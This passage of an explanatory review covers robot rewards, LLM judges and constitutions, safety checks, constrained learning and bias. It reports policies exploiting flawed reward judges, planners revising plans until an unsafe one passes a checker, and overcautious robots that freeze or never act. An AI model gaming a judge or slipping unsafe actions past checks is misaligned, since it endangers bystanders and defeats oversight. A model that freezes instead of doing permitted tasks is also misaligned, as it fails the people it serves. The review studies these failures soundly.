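Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting behaviour:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

A smaller β lets the policy move further from where it started. Suppose 20 per cent of attempts succeed and score 0.8, 15 per cent open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and the other 65 per cent achieve little and score 0.2. With β at 0.5, successes rise to 39 per cent. Wrong-drawer attempts also rise, to 24 per cent, even though the judge scores them lower than successes. Both replace low-scoring attempts.

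This makes it possible to predict from the starting policy alone when training will make errors more common. In a second task, where a robot had to stack the correct cube, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would have this problem. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

They also found a repair, in which a program redraws each video to put every object not named in the instruction back in its original place. The judge scores the redrawn version, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. The physical arm opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials with this repair and 24.2 per cent without it. The repair could backfire in a corridor, because putting pedestrians back where they started would erase the evidence that the robot had made them jump aside.

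*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that write text. Training reinforces an exploit of the judge only if the policy happens to produce it. Before training, only 19 of a model's 174,760 answers fell into any of 14 known families of exploits. Testing the judge alone therefore doesn't show which flaws will matter. Rare exploits can still have a large effect on hard tasks, where an exploit may be the only attempt in its group that earns any reward. For a robot, navigating a packed corridor could be such a task.

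### Written rules that check a plan

In 2009, roboticists said that they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Google DeepMind first wrote a list of rules for its robots by hand, then found a way to generate such lists, which it calls *constitutions*. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, describe the steps:

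1. A vision-language model looks for a way to make an ordinary photo from a robot's camera risky, such as adding a small child, and an image generator makes the change.
2. The model writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules that would forbid the bad ones.
3. A program merges thousands of such rules into a shorter list.
4. The model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule and repeats. "Never injure a human", for example, would forbid surgery until an amendment allows for minimising harm.

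To check an instruction, a model receives the constitution, an image and a description of the situation. It judges whether the instruction breaks a rule, and can also name the rule and suggest a safer action.

The ASIMOV benchmark compares models' answers with people's judgements. On questions based on hospital injury reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7 per cent of the time without a constitution and 94.7 per cent with a generated one. With Asimov's Three Laws as the constitution, agreement fell to 87.6 per cent.

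Across the whole benchmark, the model scored 84.3 per cent with the best constitution and 58.6 per cent without one. Most of that gap comes from tests in which the model was prompted to treat good as bad. In ordinary tests it scored 83.6 per cent with no constitution, 79.1 per cent with a list of 32 generated rules, and 85.6 per cent with either a list of 128 or a version of the Hippocratic Oath. Constitutions therefore help a great deal when the model has been prompted to invert its judgements, but otherwise they add little and can lower its score.

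Checking a plan also requires the model to see the danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of September 2025 recognised the likely injury in 92.3 per cent of written scenarios. On video, Claude Opus 4.1 did 27 points worse and GPT-5 40 points worse. When asked to point to objects that a robot could safely handle within limits such as a maximum weight, models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The smaller, faster models that fit on a robot generally did worse.

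Newer models have improved. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person approached and restarted it only once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is unsure. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* calls the detection of people "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

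### Rules at work on current models

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of written rules on moving robots. A general model such as GPT-6 Astra plans the movements of an arm, and its prompt includes a written safety policy. A second, faster model applies the same policy to the instruction, to each proposed action, and again just before the gripper opens or pours. It uses the current camera images to produce a safety score. If an action's score is too low, the planner has to find another action.

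The table shows the share of runs that caused harm or came close to it, such as by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

| Planner | Simulation, no policy | Simulation, with policy and checks | Physical arm, no policy | Physical arm, with policy and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
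| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 23.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 76.9% | 38.5% |

These are large improvements, and the robots also completed more tasks safely. However, each figure for the physical arm comes from only 13 runs. Even if none of the 13 runs caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The checks lengthened the average simulated run only slightly, from 245 to 249 seconds. An earlier version used a general model, GPT-6 Luna, which took about 20 seconds per check. But four minutes for a tabletop task is far too slow for a corridor, where the planner would have to respond to a pedestrian within about a second.

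The robots became too cautious when people were beside the physical arm. The tasks included moving a cleaver around somebody's hand and handing a person a small knife. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon completed neither safely, with or without the checks. Many runs never reached the required movement. An arm that does nothing has a low harm rate, as does a robot that freezes in a crowd, but neither completes its task. In simulation, the same tasks had rarely stopped the two GPT models.

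### Coverage against accountability

Designers can't write a reward term for every situation a robot might meet, but a language or vision model with broad general knowledge doesn't need one. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, for example, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting the dumbbell it has to put there. In another, a person asks for a pan that has been on the heat. Such a model could also recognise a queue at the lift, which is hard to define in code. But its knowledge comes from human writing and images, and can include human prejudices.

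Using language and vision models to write or judge rewards makes it harder to establish why a robot acts as it does. Reward code is the easiest of the three to audit, because an engineer can run it on recorded trips and look for absurd scores, such as ten points for standing still. Comparing the code with a hand-written reward is less useful, since the rewards in *Eureka* mostly correlated only weakly with human ones but still performed better. A constitution is readable in principle, but the highest-scoring one is about 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel, and reading it does not show how a model will apply it. A vision-language score comes with no text to inspect, so auditors have to test it on examples.

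The risk also depends on how the judge is used. When its score is the training reward, thousands of attempts push the policy towards behaviour the judge wrongly rewards. This pressure is much weaker when the judge only vetoes plans, but a planner that keeps revising a rejected plan can still find an unsafe one that passes. If a check wrongly approved 5 per cent of unsafe plans, and its errors were independent, a planner that made ten unsafe proposals would get at least one through about 40 per cent of the time. The quality of the planner therefore matters as much as that of the judge. With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as planners, over 99.9 per cent of the actions that passed Zhu and colleagues' checks were safe. The weaker GPT-6 Luna proposed more unsafe actions, some of which passed, and it still caused harm in 12.7 per cent of simulated runs.

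## Rules and hard limits outside the reward

Zhu and colleagues' checks use rules written in English, which a model has to interpret every time. Designers can state some requirements more exactly, as a number the robot must stay below or as a logical formula, and keep them separate from the reward. Engineers can then retune the reward without changing these requirements, as with the safety controller on a factory arm.

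### A limit on the average

The most common way to train a robot under a limit is *constrained reinforcement learning*. The robot collects a reward and, separately, a cost that counts whatever the limit is about. The problem is to

maximise the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the limit. Learning algorithms usually solve this by putting a price λ on each unit of cost, which turns the problem into an ordinary one with the score

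return − λ × (cost − d)

This is the *Lagrangian* method. It looks like a penalty, but the designer chooses d and the algorithm finds λ. After each round of training, it compares the average cost with the limit:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average cost − d), but never below 0

In the corridor example, the delivery robot loses 1.8 points if it squeezes past the nurse at the trolley and 0.025 points for each step it waits. Suppose it meets one such nurse per trip, the wait is equally likely to be any length from 0 to 200 steps, and the robot can tell how long it will be. Without a limit, the robot squeezes past whenever the wait is longer than 72 steps, which is on 64 per cent of trips. The hospital allows one squeeze in ten trips. With a step size of 1, the first update raises λ from 0 to 0.54, and later updates keep raising it until it reaches 2.7.

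| | λ | Squeezes past if the wait exceeds | Share of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet ward, no limit | 0 | 72 steps | 64% |
| Quiet ward, limit of 10% | 2.7 | 180 steps | 10% |
| Busy ward (waits up to 400 steps), same λ | 2.7 | 180 steps | 55% |
| Busy ward, λ updated | 7.2 | 360 steps | 10% |

The third row shows what happens when the penalty stays fixed. Even if a designer had tuned it carefully on the quiet ward, the robot would squeeze past nurses on more than half of its trips on the busy one. A limit of 10 per cent means the same thing on both wards, but the robot has to train on the busy ward before λ adjusts.

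The limit applies only to the average, so it does not bound the worst case. If the limit is an average contact force of 1 newton per trip, a robot can make 99 trips without touching anyone, hit somebody with 100 newtons on the next, and still comply. The robot can also comply while affecting the same people every time. In the quiet ward, all the squeezes happen to the nurses who need the longest.

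Sometimes the best permitted policy involves choosing at random. If every wait lasted exactly 100 steps, the robot would always squeeze past when λ was below 0.7 and never when it was above. To use its full allowance, it would have to squeeze past on one trip in ten, picked at random, which satisfies the formula but leaves the nurse unable to predict what the robot will do.

The algorithm also meets the limit only at the end of training, after breaking it many times while λ was still rising. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real ward the robot needs something that prevents each one.

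### Blocking a command before it runs

A *shield* is a program that checks each command against a model of what could happen next and replaces any that could lead to a rule violation. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. A *control barrier function* does a similar job with continuous quantities such as speed and distance. Its value, h, is positive while the robot has a safety margin and zero when that margin is gone.

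Suppose the robot drives straight towards a nurse who is standing still, and must stop 25 cm short. Let d be the distance to that stopping line, v the robot's speed and a its strongest braking. Stopping takes v²/2a metres, so the room to spare is

h = d − v²/2a

The rule is that h may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

As h gets close to zero, it has to shrink ever more slowly, so it never goes below zero. For this robot, the rule works out as a cap on acceleration:

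acceleration ≤ a × (αh/v − 1)

With braking of 1 m/s², α at 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the cap is as follows.

| Distance to the line | h | The robot may |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 3 m | accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² |
| 4 m | 2 m | hold its speed |
| 3 m | 1 m | brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder |
| 2 m | 0 m | only brake at the full 1 m/s² |

The robot carries out any command from the learned policy that is within the cap, and the filter replaces any other command with the nearest permitted one. A simple shield could let the robot drive at 2 m/s until about 2 m from the line and then brake as hard as it can, which is equally safe in theory but alarming for the nurse.

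Both methods depend on the accuracy of the numbers in them. As with the factory arm, the robot needs extra room for the distance a person covers while it brakes. If the nurse walks towards it at speed w, that distance is w × v/a metres. The table gives the distance the robot needs at 2 m/s, assuming a wet floor halves its deceleration.

| Person | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 2.0 m | 4.0 m |
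| Walking towards it at 1.6 m/s | 5.2 m | 10.4 m |
| Running towards it at 3 m/s | 8.0 m | 16.0 m |

If a shield assumes that people stand still, and somebody walks towards the robot just as it starts its last-moment braking, they collide after 0.7 seconds, with the robot still moving at 1.3 m/s. This doesn't violate the shield's mathematical guarantee, which covers only people who stand still. If the designer instead assumes the worst case in the table, the robot can hardly ever drive at 2 m/s in a hospital.

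The guarantee also depends on the robot detecting people in time. If someone can step out of a doorway 1 m ahead and walk towards the robot, the robot has 75 cm left before the line and must already be moving at 0.4 m/s or less. The filter therefore has to slow the robot at every open door, even when nobody is behind it. The calculation also assumes that a stationary robot is safe, which is false in the corridor described earlier, where fast stretchers fill the width.

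### The reward for an empty crossing

Many rules of conduct cannot be absolute limits. A robot should not drive between two people who are talking, but it should if they are blocking the only way out of a fire. Researchers who study norms therefore often write each rule as a separate logical formula and attach a reward or penalty to it. This keeps the rule outside the task reward, so people can read and change it, but still lets the robot break it if it has to.

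De Giacomo and colleagues introduced one such method, the *restraining bolt*, in 2019 and named it after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. It expresses rules as formulas in a logic with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A small program tracks each formula during the trip, and the robot receives that program's state along with its sensor readings, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier. The robot earns a bonus whenever a formula holds.

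The bonus causes problems with conditional rules. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), where two of the researchers explain their work, gives the example of a rule that vehicles must stop if a pedestrian is at the crossing. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the vehicle also earns the bonus at every step when no pedestrian is there.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for arriving and 0.2 for every step in which the rule holds, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it delivers its load in 50 steps, it collects 6.05 points for arriving and 7.9 in bonuses, or about 14. If it parks permanently at an empty crossing, it collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20. Parking earns more than delivering whenever the bonus is above 0.1. A smaller bonus gets the robot moving, but may not be enough to make it stop for pedestrians.

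In some tasks, no bonus for following a rule works. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, give an example from a grid game in which a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. Each item earns 50 points when collected and 100 when sold. A rule forbids cutting wood, and the merchant earns a bonus of r for every step without a violation. The discount factor is 0.9.

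The merchant will leave the tree alone only if r is worth more than the wood, which brings 50 points at once and 100 points six steps later:

r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ = 103.14

But the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits and keep trying hopelessly to escape. This earns five more bonuses than going to market and is the better choice unless r is below 59.99. No value of r is both above 103.14 and below 59.99, so the merchant either cuts the wood or procrastinates.

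A lower discount factor would open a gap between the two bounds. At 0.5, any bonus between 51.56 and about 6,660 would satisfy both. But a sale ten steps away would then be worth a tenth of a point, so the merchant would have almost no reason to go to market.

In the better solution, Neufeld and colleagues reverse the formula so that it describes the violation ("a pedestrian is at the crossing and the vehicle does not stop") and subtract points when the violation occurs. The vehicle then earns nothing at an empty crossing. In the merchant's case, any penalty above 103.14 protects the tree, and the merchant no longer gains by staying with the bandits. The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 reduced obligations to statements about what brings a sanction.

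Penalties may still leave loopholes. A robot that loses points for failing to stop might learn to speed up and clear the crossing just before a pedestrian reaches it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on learning under norms, offers a preliminary definition of "norm avoidance" and a partial remedy.

### Duties that follow a broken rule

Some duties, which philosophers call *contrary-to-duty obligations*, apply only when another duty has been broken. In Robohub's driving example, a car should keep 10 m from the vehicles in front and behind. If the vehicle behind gets closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more room in front. Similarly, a delivery robot might have a duty to stay 25 cm away from people and, if it comes closer, to stop and let the person move first.

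A single formula that requires both duties does not work, because the second duty applies only after the robot has broken the first. By then the whole formula is already false, so ignoring the second duty brings no further penalty. Separate penalties solve this because each violation subtracts its own points.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this by giving the merchant two rules. It had to stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attacked it there, it had to hand over its goods instead of fighting. The merchant lost 5 points for breaking the first rule and 120 for breaking the second. To move forward, it had to cross one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. The merchant then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through it offered more to collect. This worked only because the program reset after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have received the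 same punishment whether or not it entered the second area.

### Ranking the rules

Neufeld and colleagues had found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error, which gets harder when rules conflict. In their 2025 paper *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan instead had the designer rank the rules by importance and used an algorithm to work out the penalties. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the robot keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each objective, here one for the task and one for each rule.

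1. The algorithm finds all policies that would be best under some set of penalties.
2. Among these it picks the ones with the fewest expected violations of the top rule, then, of those, the ones with the fewest violations of the second rule, and so on. Task reward comes last.
3. It calculates the smallest penalties that make the chosen policy score highest.
4. The robot trains with those penalties.

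Any policy optimal under these penalties provably breaks the rules as little as the ranking allows. Later violations count for less, as later rewards do in the discounted return.

In the first experiment, the merchant's top rule was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to avoid dangerous areas. With only the second rule, it circled near its home until time ran out, because every route to the market led through danger. With both rules, it crossed one dangerous area and avoided the next. The penalties were 15.5 points for arriving late and 57.5 for entering danger, so ranking the rules by penalty would reverse their priority. A penalty only has to outweigh what the robot would gain by breaking the rule, and the dangerous route was lucrative, so entering danger needed a larger penalty.

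A second experiment repeated the test with the bandits, and penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough, lower than the hand-picked 5 and 120. The third changed the rules during a run. The merchant could not cut wood at first, but after 15 steps an exception allowed it to if it was carrying none. It passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the rest alone. Because each rule has its own estimate, designers can switch a rule on or off without repeating the slowest part of the calculation. A hospital could use this for a rule that applies only at night.

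The method is far from ready for use in a hospital robot, though. The merchant moves around a small grid, and the calculation for the two conflicting rules took about two and a half hours on a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict rankings of rules also fail when risk is unavoidable. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) describes a self-driving car whose top rule is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays parked in the garage, where there is none.

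They therefore weaken the ranking. They try out many sets of penalties, train policies with each and choose the set whose policies score best on

task score + b × compliance with rank 1 rules + b² × compliance with rank 2 rules

where rank 2 is the more important and each part is a share of its maximum. With b at 10, one percentage point of compliance with the top rule is worth ten points of compliance with the lower one. A large improvement in a minor rule can then justify a tiny loss in a major one. When they raised b, compliance with the top rule improved only marginally, while compliance with the lower rule got much worse.

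They tested this in Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts for extra points. One rule forbids eating ghosts. A conflicting, more important rule requires the player to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, so the best result is eating exactly one ghost per game. A third rule requires a pause after each ghost. The table shows averages for policies trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

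| Rules in force | Games without a ghost by 100 points | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Eat no ghosts | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Eat no ghosts, but one by 100 points | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| The same, with a pause after each ghost | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1,030 |

These are good results for rules that contradict each other, but they depend on the learning algorithm. With the penalties chosen for PPO, DQN, another standard algorithm, broke the more important of the two conflicting rules in 41 per cent of games and won only 18 per cent. When the player had to learn from images of the game instead of a list of positions, it could not learn the conflicting rules well.

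The experiment also compared penalties with two methods that use a planner, with a simplified model of the game, to correct decisions that would break a rule. These methods averaged 0.06 and 0.19 forbidden ghosts per game, compared with 0.005 for the penalties, and had slightly lower scores. The differences mostly disappeared under a rule that allowed one colour of ghost. Outside correction is therefore not necessarily stricter than a well-chosen penalty, since it can be wrong wherever its model is wrong. However, the penalties needed far more training games, and their rate of about one violation in 200 games is an average rather than a hard limit.

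Rules are also easier to check in Pac-Man than on a hospital ward, because the program always has a record of whether a ghost has been eaten. A robot first has to recognise that a pedestrian is at the crossing or that two people are talking. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that recognition mistakes would lead to undeserved or missing punishments during training.

### Norms and personal preferences

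Somebody has to decide what goes on the list and in which order. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough people in a community follow it and demand it of one another. Queueing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is a preference, because many people do it and nobody demands it of others.

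An ordinary reward function combines personal preferences and rules that protect other people into a single score. If a patient is bored of waiting and tells the robot to pass closer, the robot can do so when it passes that patient. But it should not cut the queue at the lift at the same patient's request, because other people would lose out and the patient has no right to waive the rule for them. A reward learned from the patient's choices treats the two requests alike.

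Norms also depend heavily on the setting. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and asked what people are supposed to do there or are not allowed to do. They took the ten most common answers of each kind for each of eight settings. Of the 80 things people are supposed to do, 70 came up in only one setting, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A list of rules from a restaurant would therefore be a poor starting point for a hospital robot.

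People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In a second study, 100 people judged whether given norms applied to a picture. They almost unanimously accepted the things one is supposed to do in the setting shown, but they also accepted about half of the things one is supposed to do in other settings. A hospital that gives its staff a list of proposed rules to tick may therefore get more agreement than one that asks them to name the rules. Malle and colleagues recommend also using training materials, manuals and interviews, then refining the list with feedback on what the robot proposes to do.

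Malle said in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that a robot should learn the norms of its community. This leaves a lot open, as the article's own examples show. In one, a patient with cancer begs a robot nurse for more morphine while the doctor is away. In another, a person wants the lift that a delivery robot needs. Patients, relatives and staff may all belong to the hospital's community and still rank the rules differently.

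*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations of conflicting norms into one *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning that no other policy would satisfy one set of norms better without satisfying another worse. The researchers tested the method on simulated delivery and emergency tasks. Usually many policies are Pareto-optimal, including some that give one group almost everything it wants, so people still have to choose among them.

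### ISO 13482 and the passer-by

Safety standards partly determine some limits. ISO 13482, from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, which industrial standards do not cover. In 2021, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard argued that it does not adequately protect bystanders when robots work in public spaces, and called for a new standard.

A revision is under way, but it addresses the criticism only partly, if at all. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers personal and professional service robots. Its clauses on collisions, people's awareness of the robot and the robot's autonomous decisions could all help passers-by. However, its list of main changes includes data protection, lifts and wearable robots, but not bystanders or public places. The draft sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, which matters for delivery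 robots that have to cross streets. It also excludes robots that are medical devices or travel faster than 20 km/h.

The final draft entered formal approval in July 2025, and the iTeh standards catalogue lists it as not published. ISO says it is still in the approval phase and will replace the 2014 edition.

The 2024 draft refers to other standards for figures such as how fast people approach a machine. According to a footnote, designers should consider whether those figures suit "the intended users of the robot, especially for elderly people and children". But a visitor's child who runs down the corridor is not an intended user of a delivery cart. If the cart's designers planned for adults walking at 1.6 m/s, it will allow 5.2 m for stopping on a dry floor, when it needs 8 m for the running child.

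## How a reward can lead to unequal treatment

*Social bias* is unfair treatment. It often involves *protected attributes*, which are personal characteristics, such as age, sex, ethnicity and disability, that discrimination law forbids as grounds for worse treatment. A reward function can produce social bias without mentioning any of these attributes. For example, a stopping distance calculated for adults puts a running child at greater risk, although nobody intended to treat children worse.

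Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, sort the sources of bias in robots that learn into four levels.

| Level | Where bias enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting and processing training data | Recordings show staff steering wide of some patients |
| Model | Training, including the designer's choices | The reward counts only finished requests |
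| Implementation | Deployment and operation | Staff cannot tell why the robot keeps skipping one room |
| Social structure | The society around the robot | Older people live mostly in districts that take longer to reach |

The levels overlap, and one unfair outcome can involve several of them. Londoño and colleagues accept this, but argue that the taxonomy still helps people decide where to intervene.

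### A ward robot that counts finished requests

Suppose a ward robot fetches water, blankets and newspapers, and earns one point for each finished request. Most requests take 5 minutes. Requests from patients who speak or move slowly take 10 minutes, because the robot has to listen for longer and wait while they take the item.

A quick request earns the robot 0.2 points a minute and a slow one 0.1. If the queue is full and always contains a quick request, the highest-scoring policy serves only the group that makes quick requests.

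| Policy | Quick requests per hour | Slow requests per hour | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Equal time for each group | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The robot needs no record of anyone's age or disability to treat people unequally. It only has to predict how long a request will take, which it can learn from room numbers or the length of earlier conversations. Under British and European Union law, this could count as *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule that applies equally to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

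The problem remains when the queue is shorter. If patients make eight quick requests and four slow ones an hour, the robot has 80 minutes of work to do each hour. It finishes all the quick requests and two of the slow ones. A manager may be satisfied to see that the robot completes 83 per cent of requests, even though it completes only half of those from slower patients.

Subtracting a point for every minute that each patient waits would not fix this. If a quick 5-minute request and a slow 10-minute request arrive together, taking the quick one first means waits of 5 and 15 minutes, or 20 in total, while taking the slow one first means waits of 10 and 15, or 25. The robot still serves the quick patient first, even if the slow patient has already waited an hour, because the next minute of waiting loses one point whoever the patient is.

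The neglect can also reinforce itself, because the robot gets no practice with patients it never serves. With practice, it might learn to handle their slow requests in 7 minutes.

### Habits and majorities

Recordings of people can contain prejudice that nobody intended to teach. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, who waited 32 per cent longer to cross than white pedestrians.

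Inverse reinforcement learning can turn such a habit into a reward, and the robot can then treat people more unequally than the drivers did. Suppose that drivers in the recordings stop for 80 per cent of pedestrians in one group and 60 per cent in another. Under the maximum entropy model described earlier, stopping scores ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points more than driving on for the first group, and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points more for the second. If the designer then subtracts 1 point for the delay that stopping causes on urgent trips, stopping scores 0.39 points more than driving on for the first group but 0.59 points less for the second. On those trips, a robot that always picks the action with the higher score stops for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

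To treat two groups unequally, a robot needs some input that distinguishes them, but nobody has to label the groups. Londoño and colleagues warn that a model trained on people's paths may encode gender even where a human could not tell it from a path. Removing gender from the data doesn't help if several other features together carry the same information. In a corridor, these features could include walking speed, height, clothing and Pohland and colleagues' estimate of how erratically someone moves.

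A reward can also disadvantage a minority when nobody is prejudiced. If 85 of 100 patients prefer a quick, close pass and the other 15, who are unsteady on their feet, prefer a wide one, a single reward fitted to all their choices scores the close pass 1.7 points higher. The robot then passes all 100 closely. The choices also don't show how much each patient minds, so the reward doesn't reflect that the 15 are afraid of falling while the 85 may save two seconds each.

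Those 15 patients may not even be in the data. Hao and colleagues tested their dressing robot on people aged 21 to 39, although many people who need help dressing are much older. Londoño and colleagues explain that small groups do badly even when the data include them because training improves average performance, and the quickest way to raise an average is to do better on the largest group.

### People the detector misses

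A robot cannot account for the discomfort of someone it has not detected. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) summarises audits in which person detectors were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A 2019 study by Martim Brandão, one of the paper's co-authors, found that pedestrian detectors' miss rates differed by age and gender. Later work cited by Yoldas and colleagues found that traffic recognition models did worse on classes that were rare in their training data. An image model used in robotics also identified pictures of Black people as "human" less often than pictures of other people.

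The effect of a missed detection depends on where the score is calculated. A simulator has everyone's exact position, so a policy trained there gets the correct penalties, but on the ward it can't avoid a person who is missing from its input. A planner that scores paths while driving gives no penalty for passing close to a missed person. If the robot keeps learning on the ward, the missing penalty also teaches it that passing that close is acceptable.

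In Shen and colleagues' reward table, a robot loses 0.5 points for each step it spends 20 cm from a person, so squeezing past someone for four steps at that distance should lose it 2 points. If its detector misses adults in 10 per cent of steps and children in 30 per cent, the average recorded loss is 1.8 points for an adult and 1.4 for a child. Waiting for 64 steps instead loses 1.6 points. Leaving the other reward terms aside, a robot that can tell adults from children by height will therefore learn to wait for adults and squeeze past children.

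Hard limits don't help if they rely on the same detector. Suppose the robot checks its camera ten times a second. At 2 m/s it travels 60 cm during three checks. If errors are independent, then at the miss rates above it would miss an adult three times in a row 0.1 per cent of the time and a child 2.7 per cent of the time. A threefold difference in single images becomes a 27-fold difference in late braking. Both percentages would probably be higher in practice, because whatever hides a person in one image is usually still there in the next.

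A laser scanner that stops the robot for any object avoids this problem, since it doesn't have to recognise a person. But it can't give a person more room than it gives a laundry basket, and software that looks for people in the scanner's data can also miss some people. Vaglio and colleagues' best robot was trained only among pedestrians with two moving legs, so it never encountered a wheelchair in training.

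### Districts that a route leaves out

Where people live can have the same effect as a protected attribute in the data. Azeem and colleagues cite research, including work by Brandão and others, in which planning algorithms for disaster response and delivery robots inherited the age and racial segregation of cities. The algorithms did not need data on anyone's age or race, because these groups already lived in different areas.

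A rescue drone might have two hours of battery and earn a point for each person it finds. Suppose it finds 40 people an hour in a dense district and 35 an hour in an outlying one, where more of the residents are old. It would find 80 people if it spent both hours in the dense district, and 75 if it spent an hour in each. It would therefore never visit the outlying district, in order to find five more people.

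That is hard to defend, but the judgment depends on the numbers. If the drone found only 15 people an hour in the outlying district, dividing its time would mean finding 55 people instead of 80, and many people would then accept the unequal search. A drone rewarded only for the total would make the same choice in both cases. For deliveries, maximizing the total is harder to justify, because a late parcel in the dense district does much less harm than a late rescue, and the same outlying streets would lose out every day.

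### What a language model assumes about people

When a language model writes a reward, judges a robot or picks its next action, its output reflects associations from its training text. Azeem and colleagues tested how two models respond to descriptions of people. They took tasks from existing robotics research, such as choosing how far away to stand, and wrote each as an unfinished sentence. They inserted a description such as "an autistic person" and calculated the probability each model assigned to each permitted ending. SayCan, a well-known system for controlling robots with language models, rates possible actions in the same way.

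The models were GPT-3.5, which many robotics papers had used, and Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on a robot. The table lists the main groups to which each model gave the named answer. The researchers included some offensive terms because users might say them.

| Task and answer | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Would prefer the robot to stand "far" away | Autistic people | Atheist and Jewish people |
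| "Low" trust as a partner in manufacturing | Blind, paralysed, "mute" and "gypsy" people | Black people and several nationalities, mostly from the global south |
| "Low" rescue priority | White, able-bodied, cisgender and atheist people | White and able-bodied people, men, women and several nationalities |
| Room probably "dirty" | Children, teenagers, people with ADHD, "gypsy" people | Black people |
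| "High" security risk | Iraqi people | Muslim, Jewish, Black and Middle-Eastern people, among others |

GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers a probability close to zero for most people but close to one for a few groups, so an audit that averaged over all groups could make it look almost harmless. Mistral gave harmful answers some probability for almost everyone, but less than GPT-3.5 gave them for those few groups. GPT-3.5 also predicted a dirty room for a person described as "gypsy" but not for one described as Romani, although English speakers use both words for the same people.

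In other tasks, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two people. The probability that it would ask a non-disabled person to carry a heavy box was on average 98 percentage points higher than the probability that it would ask a disabled person. For cooking dinner, the difference was 67 points. The type of disability hardly mattered, so the model was less likely to choose deaf people even for work that deafness does not affect.

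Low trust could also affect what a robot learns. The manufacturing task comes from research in which trust partly determines how much weight the robot gives a person's commands. Suppose an arm that learns from pushes, like Losey and colleagues', multiplied each update to its reward by its trust in the worker. If its trust were 0.9 for one worker and 0.3 for a blind coworker, the blind coworker would have to push three times as often to get the same change.

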